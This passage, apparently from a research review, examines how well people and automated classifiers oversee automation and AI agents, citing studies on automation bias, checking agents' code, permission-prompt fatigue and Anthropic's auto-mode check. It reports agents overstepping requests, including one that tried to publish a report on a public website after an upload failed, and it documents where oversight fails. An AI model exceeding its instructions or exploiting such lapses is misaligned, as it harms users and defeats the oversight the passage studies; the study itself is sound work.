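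### Was it the right kind of failure?

In their reply, Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with real operators but denied that it had tested their claim. Their main objection was that the crews faced a fault in the plant, such as a valve that didn't close, while the computerised procedures continued to work. When a system that helps people manage faults is itself working, a more capable version might well improve their performance. A test of the lumberjack effect would have required the procedure system itself to fail, by disappearing suddenly, suggesting a wrong step or not reporting a critical condition.

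This objection is persuasive for failure performance, since the prediction is about what happens when people lose help they have come to rely on, and these crews never lost it. The experiment is still useful because operators of a real plant need to cope with broken valves as well as broken software.

Wickens and his co-authors also criticise the measure of awareness. Operators had to say how important various readings were in a given situation. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, which she needs to know to respond to a fault. The measure may therefore have captured general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning had defended it in 2018 by noting that it responded to changes in the scenarios and had worked well in another experiment.

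The reply raises three further problems. The study didn't measure routine performance, so it couldn't test for a trade-off between routine performance and performance when something goes wrong. Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a real difference. And Jamieson and Skraaning gave little weight to the operators' ratings, which fitted the model. Such ratings can be wrong, since people who feel cut off from a process may still control it well, but these came from professionals describing the problem under study.

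Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They continued to warn designers about the lack of evidence from complex workplaces. Wickens and colleagues, however, consider the question open. The experiment's published results don't show that professionals are exempt from the trade-off, because a null result from a small number of crews can't rule out a moderate effect. But there is still little direct evidence of the lumberjack effect among the people who run dangerous systems.

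The results of another set of nuclear experiments were closer to the prediction. Tao compared paper, electronic and computer-based emergency procedures. With the more automated versions, operators performed better and had a lower mental workload, but their situation awareness was poorer. The awareness result conflicts with Jamieson and Skraaning's, perhaps partly because the researchers measured awareness differently.

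Studies of driving disagree in similar ways. The meta-analysis *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed findings on cars that steer and control their speed under supervision. In some studies the driver's mental workload moved away from a suitable level, while in others it was about the same as in manual driving. Some studies also found that drivers looked away from the road much more often. Workload ratings alone would therefore be a poor safety test, since a driver can report the same effort while looking away from the road more.

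### What an experimenter can control

The main advantage of these experiments is that researchers decide when the automation fails and know the correct response. They can give two groups the same task and failure and change only the automation. This is why researchers can attribute the missed malfunctions in the complacency experiment to constant reliability. Someone studying a real accident can't rerun it with a different autopilot to see whether the crew would have noticed sooner.

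To collect enough data in an afternoon, an experimenter may have to make failures far more common than they would be at work. The first failure surprises participants, but after that they may expect another. Researchers could use this effect to train people by letting them experience a failure before they start relying on the system. There is some evidence that such training changes behaviour, but none of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used it.

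Testing Bainbridge's claim about skills would require longer experiments, ideally lasting years and with operators who had never run the plant by hand. The nuclear studies can't settle it either, because the operators in the 2009 simulation were unfamiliar with automation that controlled a whole plant and so hadn't spent years depending on it. If they coped well, they may have been using the manual skills that Bainbridge expected the first generation of operators to have and later ones to lack.

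A simulator cannot reproduce the consequences of a real accident. A student who misses a simulated malfunction on a personal computer loses nothing, so she may be less careful than a pilot. Licensed operators who know that researchers are recording them may be more careful than they would be on an ordinary night shift. These effects work in opposite directions, so no simple correction would convert laboratory detection rates into workplace ones.

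The machines in these experiments also differed from software that learns. A conventional procedure system follows fixed rules, so an operator can gradually learn where it tends to go wrong. Software that learns may make different mistakes after an update, and any explanation it gives may also be wrong. These problems belong to experiments on supervising AI agents. Bainbridge set one condition that applies to both kinds of system. If a person has to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even when that is technically less efficient.

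## Experiments on people supervising AI advice and AI agents

The first experiments on supervising modern AI systems dealt with advice, where the AI recommends an answer and a person decides. Newer experiments deal with agents, which hand over finished work or ask permission to act.

### Is the pair better than the better partner?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did a task alone, how well the AI did it alone, and how well they did it together. To compare tasks scored in different ways, the paper divided each difference in performance by the standard deviation, a measure of how much scores vary.

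On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

The results depended heavily on which partner was stronger. In one set of experiments that the meta-analysis describes, people did several tasks with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
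|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The other experiments show a similar pattern. When the person was stronger than the AI, the pair outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was stronger, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, and Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely recognise a fake review has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to overrule.

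This suggests that a clerk's reviews could start to lower accuracy once the refund agent is better at the job than she is. But accuracy counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the clerk wrongly turns down ten $5 refunds and stops one $600 payment that should have been $60. Together, she and the agent make nine more mistakes than the agent would have made alone, but their mistakes add up to $50 instead of $540. In an experiment that scored only the share of correct answers, her reviews would appear to do harm.

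Human-AI pairs did worse than the better partner alone when choosing between set options, but slightly better when creating something, such as a text or an image. The gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The average result was positive in experiments that gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance, but there were only three of these, too few to establish much.

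Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the results. The agents found 420 suitable papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. Again, people with AI did better than people alone (by 0.53 standard deviations) but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (by 0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers hadn't tested the AI by itself.

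This time there was more evidence on dividing the work, and pairs did better on both comparisons when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in 2024. Both findings are tentative because the team examined many factors without correcting for the number of comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. The automated reading adds some uncertainty, since the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage themselves. When a model from another developer repeated a sample of the decisions on which full papers to include, its decisions matched the originals 83% of the time. Still, the main pattern has now appeared in two largely separate sets of experiments, although the same people did both analyses.

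### Answering before seeing the suggestion

One reason for the poor results is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Designers hoped that explanations would help people notice bad suggestions. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people rarely examine each explanation and instead form a general impression of how good the AI is. So they tested designs that make people stop and think.

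The 199 participants, recruited through an online marketplace for small paid jobs, looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they had to identify the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions, and the researchers designed it to miss the main source of carbohydrates in a quarter of the meals.

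In the ordinary versions, the AI's suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately. The three other designs delayed them. In the first, participants answered on their own and could revise their answer after seeing the AI's. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it. The table shows how often participants chose the right ingredient to remove.

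| Version | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| The three designs that delay it | 57% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, the delaying designs more than tripled the share of correct answers. But people with no AI did far better on the same meals, so the delays removed only part of the bias.

The delays also didn't improve overall accuracy. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the correct ingredient about 72% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately, and about 67% of the time with the delaying designs. People seem to have rejected more good suggestions as well as more bad ones. That would benefit a shop if following a bad suggestion harms it much more than rejecting a good one.

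Mitchell and colleagues propose that a clerk record her own decision before seeing the agent's, which resembles the first of these designs. The experiment gives this proposal some support, but the results of the three delaying designs did not differ significantly, so answering first may work no better than a short wait.

Participants found the delaying designs more complex than the ordinary ones. Across all the versions with AI, people who liked the system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses its interface by user preference could end up with one whose users catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. The delaying designs also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than they helped others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the first group. Among the others it rose only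 from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

### Checking an agent's finished work

A person supervising an AI agent may have no answer of her own to compare with the agent's. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) examines how people check code that an agent has already written. Its co-authors include Pattie Maes, who defended software agents in the 1997 debate with Shneiderman.

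Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used a coding agent for six short tasks. The agent's code had to pass automatic checks before they could move on, and the researchers had told them that these checks covered only basic functions. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it contained an obvious fault, which made the checks fail and brought up a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

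One task was to add up what each member of a club owed. The agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. A participant could expose this error by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was similar on every task, although the success rate ranged from one in twelve on a scheduling task to nine in twelve on the billing task.

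Most of them had tried to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did something beyond the compulsory checks, and Dissanayake and her co-authors traced where these efforts broke down:

- In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own code.
- In five, the participant tested a sensible risk, but not the one that mattered.
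- In five, the participant's test exposed the defect, but the participant didn't realise what the result meant.
- In four, the participant understood the problem but didn't manage to fix it.

The most common failure was therefore choosing the wrong thing to test. A refund clerk could make the same mistake by carefully adding up the amounts on her screen when the problem is that the photograph shows a different kettle. Her employer's log would still show that she had reviewed the case and taken her time.

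It's hard to tell by observing people whether they are checking well. The researchers recorded typing, eye movements and heart rate, but the last two didn't reliably separate people who fixed a defect from people who missed it. Those who fixed one spent longer on the task, 10.8 minutes against 5.8, but some of that time must have gone into the repair. They also spent a larger share of the time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, and an employer who measured activity could easily mistake this for idleness.

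Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indication of whether they had caught a defect than their confidence was. The thoroughness ratings averaged 4.1 out of 5 for defects they caught and 3.5 for those they missed. They were mainly useful for comparing one person's work across tasks, since different people could use the scale differently. An interface could ask for this rating and send low-rated cases to a second reviewer, though this would probably stop working if employees thought a low rating would count against them.

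The tasks were short, and the researchers wrote the defects themselves. Success varied so much between tasks that a different set of six defects could have produced a much higher or lower figure than 28 out of 71.

### What helped people find more errors

Several participants said that a visible failure had made them more suspicious of the agent, but the results suggest that the suspicion wore off quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9%) when one task with correct code came in between.

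A drop that large after a single success would be a serious problem for oversight, because agents succeed most of the time. But the second figure comes from only six people, and the two groups had partly different tasks. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though having so few cases limits what the adjustment can correct. They call the result suggestive. They also found no overall benefit from seeing a visible failure. Participants fixed about 39% of the silent defects that came before one and 40% of those that came after.

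Feedback seemed to help more. The six tasks came in two rounds, and after the first round participants saw which of their solutions were wrong. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. In the second round their confidence hardly changed and they were no more likely to run extra checks, but they were better at recognising a defect when they saw one.

Practice may account for some of this improvement, since there was no control group without the feedback. One participant also said that failing a task had made him suspect a trap. Employees who learn that their company plants errors might become more careful for the same reason, though they might also start looking for the kind of error it usually plants.

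Programming skill was associated with better results too. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though the exact figures are unreliable because there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no apparent difference. If that holds up, a shop that wants good reviewers should look for people who understand refunds, even if they've never used an agent.

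Another possible remedy is a clearer display. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested several displays in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lets users edit its plan and approve its actions.

In the first study, people supervised the agent with its normal display, which lists every step. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer. In six cases the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

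The second study compared three ways of summarising the agent's work. A flowchart showed its steps, a short text cited its evidence, and a checklist listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With the checklist, people recognised 65% of wrong answers, against 52% with the text and 39% with the flowchart. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A flowchart may encourage this, because a sensible sequence of steps can still contain a wrong number. However, each summary came with different tasks, so the checklist's tasks may have been easier.

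For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full display and linked each item to the evidence for it. They compared this new display with the normal one, and this time balanced the tasks between the two. People judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the normal one, a difference of two correct judgements out of 48 for each display.

The published averages imply that people recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so the new display didn't help them find more errors. The improvement came from two correct answers that people had wrongly rejected with the old display.

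The new display seemed to reduce the average time people took to correctly identify an error from 271 seconds to about 230, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. It also made people more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, raising their average confidence from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7.

One likely reason is that the checklist put a green tick beside each requirement the agent claimed to have met, even if the claim was false. A refund screen would have the same flaw if it showed a tick beside "photograph matches order" because the agent said so. A tick would be more reliable if it came from a separate check, such as software that compares the refund with the price in the order database.

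### Approving one action at a time

Both studies gave people several minutes to examine a result, but an approval prompt may get only a few seconds. Anthropic tested how well people respond to such prompts before it made automatic review the default in Claude Code.

A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about how they responded to permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. Anthropic then tested the classifier that does the automatic review on the same commands.

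The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases (13.6%), and the classifier blocked it in 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed the same.

Based on these figures, a person would probably add little to the classifier. The testers refused only six commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 of the 1,053, less than one percentage point more than the classifier stopped alone.

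In the earlier example of an agent running commands on the shop's order database, the expected loss without review was $10 per command and each prompt cost 50 cents. A clerk who caught 13.6% of the harmful commands would save $1.36 per prompt on average, so prompting her would be worthwhile. But a classifier that stopped 89% of the harmful commands would reduce the expected loss to $1.10 per command. Prompting her on every command would then pay for itself only if she caught about 45% of the harmful commands the classifier missed, and people in Anthropic's test caught 5% of such commands.

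The comparison calls for caution. Anthropic sells the product, designed the test and published the result in an announcement of the change it supported. The test suits the classifier well because it used clearly dangerous commands, which the classifier is designed to block. It also left out harmless commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair judgment would require knowing how often this one stops useful work.

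The testers also had little reason to worry about a dangerous command, because they were working in an environment set up for the study and had no code or files of their own to lose. Some may have read the command, assumed it couldn't harm anything real, and approved it to get on with the job. The 13.6% would then be a poor estimate of how often people protect their own work. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since the environment was artificial from the start. But if the number of prompts each tester saw before the dangerous one wasn't random, those who had seen 50 may have been faster and less careful to begin with.

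Nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the test. The closest independent experiment is Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), and its results look quite different. 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated agent through a day of routine tasks such as email and purchases. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

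One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, a model reviewed the actions. People in the third group set rules beforehand by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information.

The group with rules blocked the smallest share of excessive actions, 20 percentage points less than the group that approved each action and 14.5 points less than automated review. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions until the agent was ready to act, and they usually said yes when it asked. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, people had personally approved 133.

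Yan's figures imply that the group with rules stopped about 40% of the excessive actions, automated review about 54%, and people who approved each action about 60%. People therefore did roughly as well as automated review, whereas in Anthropic's test they did far worse. The experiments differed in too many ways to say which is the better guide. In Yan's, more than a third of the proposed actions were excessive and there were only 18 prompts. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, in some cases after more than 50 other prompts. People miss more of what they rarely see, so both results could be accurate for their own conditions. Work with a capable agent is probably closer to Anthropic's test, because most of what the agent proposes will be harmless.

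Setting rules in advance is a popular compromise, but it did poorly in Yan's experiment. A shop whose manager sets rules may therefore be no better protected than one whose clerk answers prompts. Most of the rules told the agent to "ask", which only postpones the decision. A rule that refuses any refund above the price paid would settle the matter without anyone's attention. It's unclear why people who had written rules approved more of the excessive actions when prompted than people who hadn't. They may have felt that their rules had already dealt with the dangerous ones.

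### Experts with something to lose

No participant in these agent studies stood to lose money, data or a job by approving the wrong thing. Professionals do, so they may behave differently. One programmer in "Looks Fine to Me" said the tasks felt unimportant and that he would check more carefully if the stakes were high.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115. The practitioners reported checking more carefully when an action was risky or didn't fit the task, and setting stricter limits for the agent around sensitive data and destructive commands. They also said that how carefully they checked depended on how much they trusted the agent and how much time they had. Important work often has deadlines, so it may not get a careful review.

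Interviews and surveys can't show how many dangerous actions these people catch. The programmers who missed silent defects were usually confident that their code was right, and they'd presumably have said so in a survey. Salerno and her co-authors also cite an eye-tracking study of code reviewers, which found that what the reviewers did differed from what they said they intended to do. Even so, practitioners' accounts are a reason not to apply the 13.6% figure to someone protecting her own company's database.

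In 28 of the 43 failures in "Looks Fine to Me", participants had made additional checks but chosen the wrong ones. Lack of effort therefore wasn't the main problem, though higher stakes would probably make people try harder. Experts should choose better checks because they know where such work usually goes wrong. The advanced programmers did best, but as a group they still missed 43% of the silent defects, in tasks far smaller than a company's real software. In the 2024 meta-analysis, pairs did well when the person was the stronger partner, which is somewhat encouraging for experts. But an expert who is stronger than this year's agent may not be stronger than next year's, and may not notice the change.

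The experiments also lasted only about an hour or a single working session. Over a year, a clerk who approves refunds might become less careful, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do over a session, or she might learn which complaints the agent misjudges.

Researchers could adapt Anthropic's method for a longer study. Approving the altered prompt had no effect, so they could in principle show professionals similar prompts during their normal work without putting that work at risk. They could show the prompts at random times, include harmless commands to measure how often people wrongly refuse, and continue for months. Participants would have to agree in advance to occasional tests, and knowing about the tests might make them more alert. But if the tests were rare enough, most people would probably stop expecting them after a few weeks.

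## What data from deployed systems show about oversight

Unlike the experiments, records from companies that run AI agents cover months of people doing their own work, with their own files at risk. However, the records show only what people clicked, so it is unclear what they read.

### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users had to approve each action, but they could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people who had reached 750 sessions.

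Experienced users also interrupted the agent more. People with around ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, and more experienced people in about 9%. A turn lasts from the user's message until the agent finishes, the agent asks a question, or the user interrupts.

Anthropic thinks that users shift to active monitoring with experience. A new user who approves every step rarely needs to interrupt, because she can refuse the next step. An experienced user lets the agent run and steps in when something goes wrong, so she has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop". A more worrying possibility is that she may have stopped checking because hundreds of sessions were uneventful, and that she interrupts for other reasons.

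The reasons for interrupting fit both readings. In Anthropic's sample, users supplied missing technical context or a correction in 32% of interruptions, as an attentive supervisor would. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may also reflect more actions per turn. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that the agent took about five actions per message from a novice and about 12 per message from an expert. "Expert" there means someone who knows the task well, not necessarily a long-standing user. But if the same gap held between new and long-standing users, interruptions would have fallen from 1 per 100 actions to 0.75.

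More interruptions do not necessarily mean better supervision. Among Anthropic staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had less to correct.

To separate the two readings, researchers would first need to know whether the same people auto-approve and interrupt. The averages would look the same if some experienced users had stopped watching altogether while others watched more closely. Researchers would also need to compare tasks of similar difficulty and follow the same users over time, since people who dislike the agent may leave long before their 750th session.

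The most useful data would link interruptions to mistakes. Researchers could collect agent actions that users later had to undo, and measure how often and how quickly someone interrupted the agent at the time. Users who are monitoring the agent should interrupt mostly just after it makes a mistake, while users who have stopped paying attention should interrupt almost as often after a good step as after a bad one.

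Even this would miss oversight by people who check the work when it is finished, such as someone who auto-approves everything and then reads every changed line. Salerno and colleagues cite interviews in which developers described four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

### When the agent stops to ask

An agent can also limit its own autonomy by asking questions. According to Anthropic, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request, and 11% to seek approval for an action. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

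*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) is an independent dataset of almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Users therefore interrupted more often than the agent asked, whereas Anthropic found the opposite. The developers in *SWE-chat* are early adopters working in public, and the two teams may have counted questions differently, so it isn't clear which result is more typical.

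These developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts. The share was about the same whether the agent or the developers wrote almost all the code.

Their corrections didn't remove every problem. When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when a person had written all of it. Different kinds of projects could explain some of the gap. But security weaknesses are also harder for users to notice than a misplaced button, because they may never show on the screen. Users kept 65% of the agent's code when it wrote nearly all of it, compared with 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny, and Anthropic's data have the same ambiguity.

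When other companies build agents on its models, Anthropic can see only the agents' individual tool calls, such as requests to run a program or send an email. In a sample of nearly a million calls, 80% appeared to come from agents with some safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person in the loop, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. People were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, compared with 67% on the most complex, where approving every step is harder.

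Anthropic's model made these classifications and sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none, so Anthropic treats the figures for human involvement as upper bounds. A transcript can include a person's words even if that person isn't directing the agent. A customer's complaint about a kettle, for example, doesn't show that a clerk is checking the refund. But a clerk might review refunds in a separate program that Anthropic can't see. The sample also counts each call separately, so an agent that edits a file 500 times has far more weight than one that makes a single large payment.

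### What a 97% approval rate means

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approved 97% of Claude Code's prompts. It took this as a sign that many people click without reading, though it acknowledged that most of the commands were probably safe.

The approval rate alone can't show whether a reviewer is careless. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a reviewer who refuses every dangerous command and no others will approve 99.9% of all commands. Suppose two reviewers each see 1,000 commands, one of them dangerous, and each refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. One refuses the dangerous command and 29 others that she would rather handle differently. The other refuses 30 at random and has a 3% chance of stopping the dangerous one.

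Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence of inattention, because most of them approved a clearly dangerous command. The 97% figure covers only the prompts that people had left on, and many had turned some or all of them off. By June 2026, about half of the people who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

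Some approval prompts also give even a careful reader little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with how agents handled files, and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some cases involved both. For example, a prompt to run a setup script may show the script's name but not what it will do to the user's files. Because the analysis covers only reported problems, it can't show how often automatic approval causes harm.

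Hospitals have studied a similar problem for much longer. Prescribing software can alert a doctor when two drugs may interact, and she can follow or override the alert. A systematic review of 23 studies, *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors overrode 46.2% to 96.2% of alerts. Reviewers judged 29.4% to 100% of those overrides appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean that doctors are ignoring good warnings or that the software produces too many bad ones.

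In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, researchers examined alert overrides at primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. They reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 clinicians who overrode alerts most often, and judged 68.2% of these overrides appropriate. The rest put patients at risk of harm such as heart damage or a sharp fall in blood pressure.

Doctors who override a drug interaction alert may still act on its warning. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) studied a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. Their most common stated reasons were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%), though some may have picked a reason just to close the window. *Overall performance of a drug–drug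 interaction clinical decision support system* points out that a doctor can override an alert and then stop one of the drugs or order a heart test because of it.

Companies that run agents could use the hospitals' method by taking a random sample of approved commands, having experts judge which ones the user should have refused, and reporting that share alongside the approval rate. In the drug studies, reviewers making such judgements agreed closely with each other.

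### Why people reject plans

Users who approved 97% of individual commands rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, usually before it has done much work, so the user can compare it with what she wants and easily ask for changes. Commands come up for approval in the middle of the job, when refusing one delays the rest of the work, and she may not understand their effects.

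This suggests designers should ask for people's judgement at the planning stage. In Anthropic's June analysis, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, so many already divide the work this way. Suppose the shop's agent proposes to refund all 40 customers who bought kettles from a faulty batch. The clerk may remember that eight of them already have replacements and change the plan. She would be less likely to catch this from 40 separate prompts, each showing a plausible $60 refund.

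Still, the 39% doesn't show that people are good at catching dangerous plans. Many rejections may reflect a preference, such as for a simpler design, and people who ask for a plan may already be more careful. A sound plan can also go wrong when the agent carries it out. Anthropic describes an internal case in which Claude failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public website, a step nobody reading the original plan would have seen. An automated check blocked the attempt.

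Plan review therefore also needs limits on individual actions, such as a cap on each refund. A plan for a particular job also differs from a general rule written in advance. In Yan's experiment, people who had written general rules approved 67% of the excessive actions they were later asked about, compared with 40% among people who reviewed each action individually.

### An automated check as the default

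Anthropic first offered its automated check for Claude Code as an option. A classifier examines each action before it runs and blocks those that look destructive. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents this as a middle way between skipping permissions altogether and approving every file change and command, which makes it impossible to start a long task and walk away. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the check the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, and in October it announced that it would extend the change to most of its Claude apps.

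If the classifier blocks an action, the agent tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to manual approval. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

To support the change, Anthropic compared manually approved sessions with auto mode sessions, using real sessions from May and June that its safety software had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the share was 2.4%.

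These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they don't show how common harm was in either mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. Serious harm would then have occurred in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, even though auto mode has the lower percentage. Auto mode's true advantage could equally be larger than the percentages suggest. Anthropic didn't publish the counts needed to work this out.

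The users weren't comparable either. Auto mode was optional at the time, so the people who chose it may have been more skilled or have reserved it for safer work. The sample included only accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. Many people in manual mode had also written rules that let commands run without a prompt, so the comparison is between auto mode and manual review as people practise it, which may involve little reviewing. That comparison is the relevant one for choosing a default, but it doesn't show what careful review would achieve.

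The safety software and the grading model can also both miss harm. If an agent deletes a backup that nobody needs for five months, the transcript of that session may look fine. Anthropic says in its June analysis that it can't observe what happens to users' work after a session.

The change of default could provide better evidence about cause. On 14 August, users who had never chosen a setting moved to auto mode, whatever their habits, while Enterprise customers initially kept the old default. Anthropic could count harmful actions per 1,000 sessions in both groups before and after that date, including sessions that its software hadn't flagged. If the rate fell only among the users who moved, self-selection could not easily explain the difference.

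The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constantly asking people to approve actions doesn't make them safe, but he objects that the classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do damage.

The effect of the 11% error rate depends on how many commands the agent runs. If the shop's agent runs 10,000 commands a year and one in a thousand is dangerous, a classifier with this error rate would let through about one dangerous command a year. A clerk who caught as few as Anthropic's testers did would let through between eight and nine. But auto mode also encourages people to leave agents running for longer. If the shop ran eight times as many commands as a result, about as many dangerous ones would get through as with the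 clerk. Willison's remedy works however many commands the agent runs, because an agent that can't reach the customer database can't delete it, though it also can't do any useful work there.

### Data from other products

OpenAI offers a similar check for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions reaching outside the restricted area in which Codex works. According to OpenAI's figures on Codex use, the share of individual users who requested at least one task estimated to take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. The Next Web points out that all of these figures come from OpenAI, which profits from the product. The figures measure how much people delegate and provide little information about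 how well they check the results.

Amplifying (2026), which tracks the public output of coding agents, estimates that developers accepted 87.5% of the changes Codex proposed to shared code on GitHub over eight weeks in summer 2026. Only 2.9% of the accepted changes had a recorded GitHub review. As with drug alerts, a missing record doesn't prove that nobody looked. A developer may have read the code on her own computer before proposing the change, and someone who works alone has no colleague to review it.

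Researchers can also gather logs without a company's help. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) combines 20,574 sessions with several agents, drawn from 1,639 public code repositories. Such collections make researchers less dependent on one company's account of its own product, but they cover only developers who make their sessions public. People who use agents for refunds, legal work or medicine may behave differently, partly because they can't check the result as easily as a programmer can test code.

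### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Hospitals also have data on how well specialists perform without AI after they have started working with it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others.

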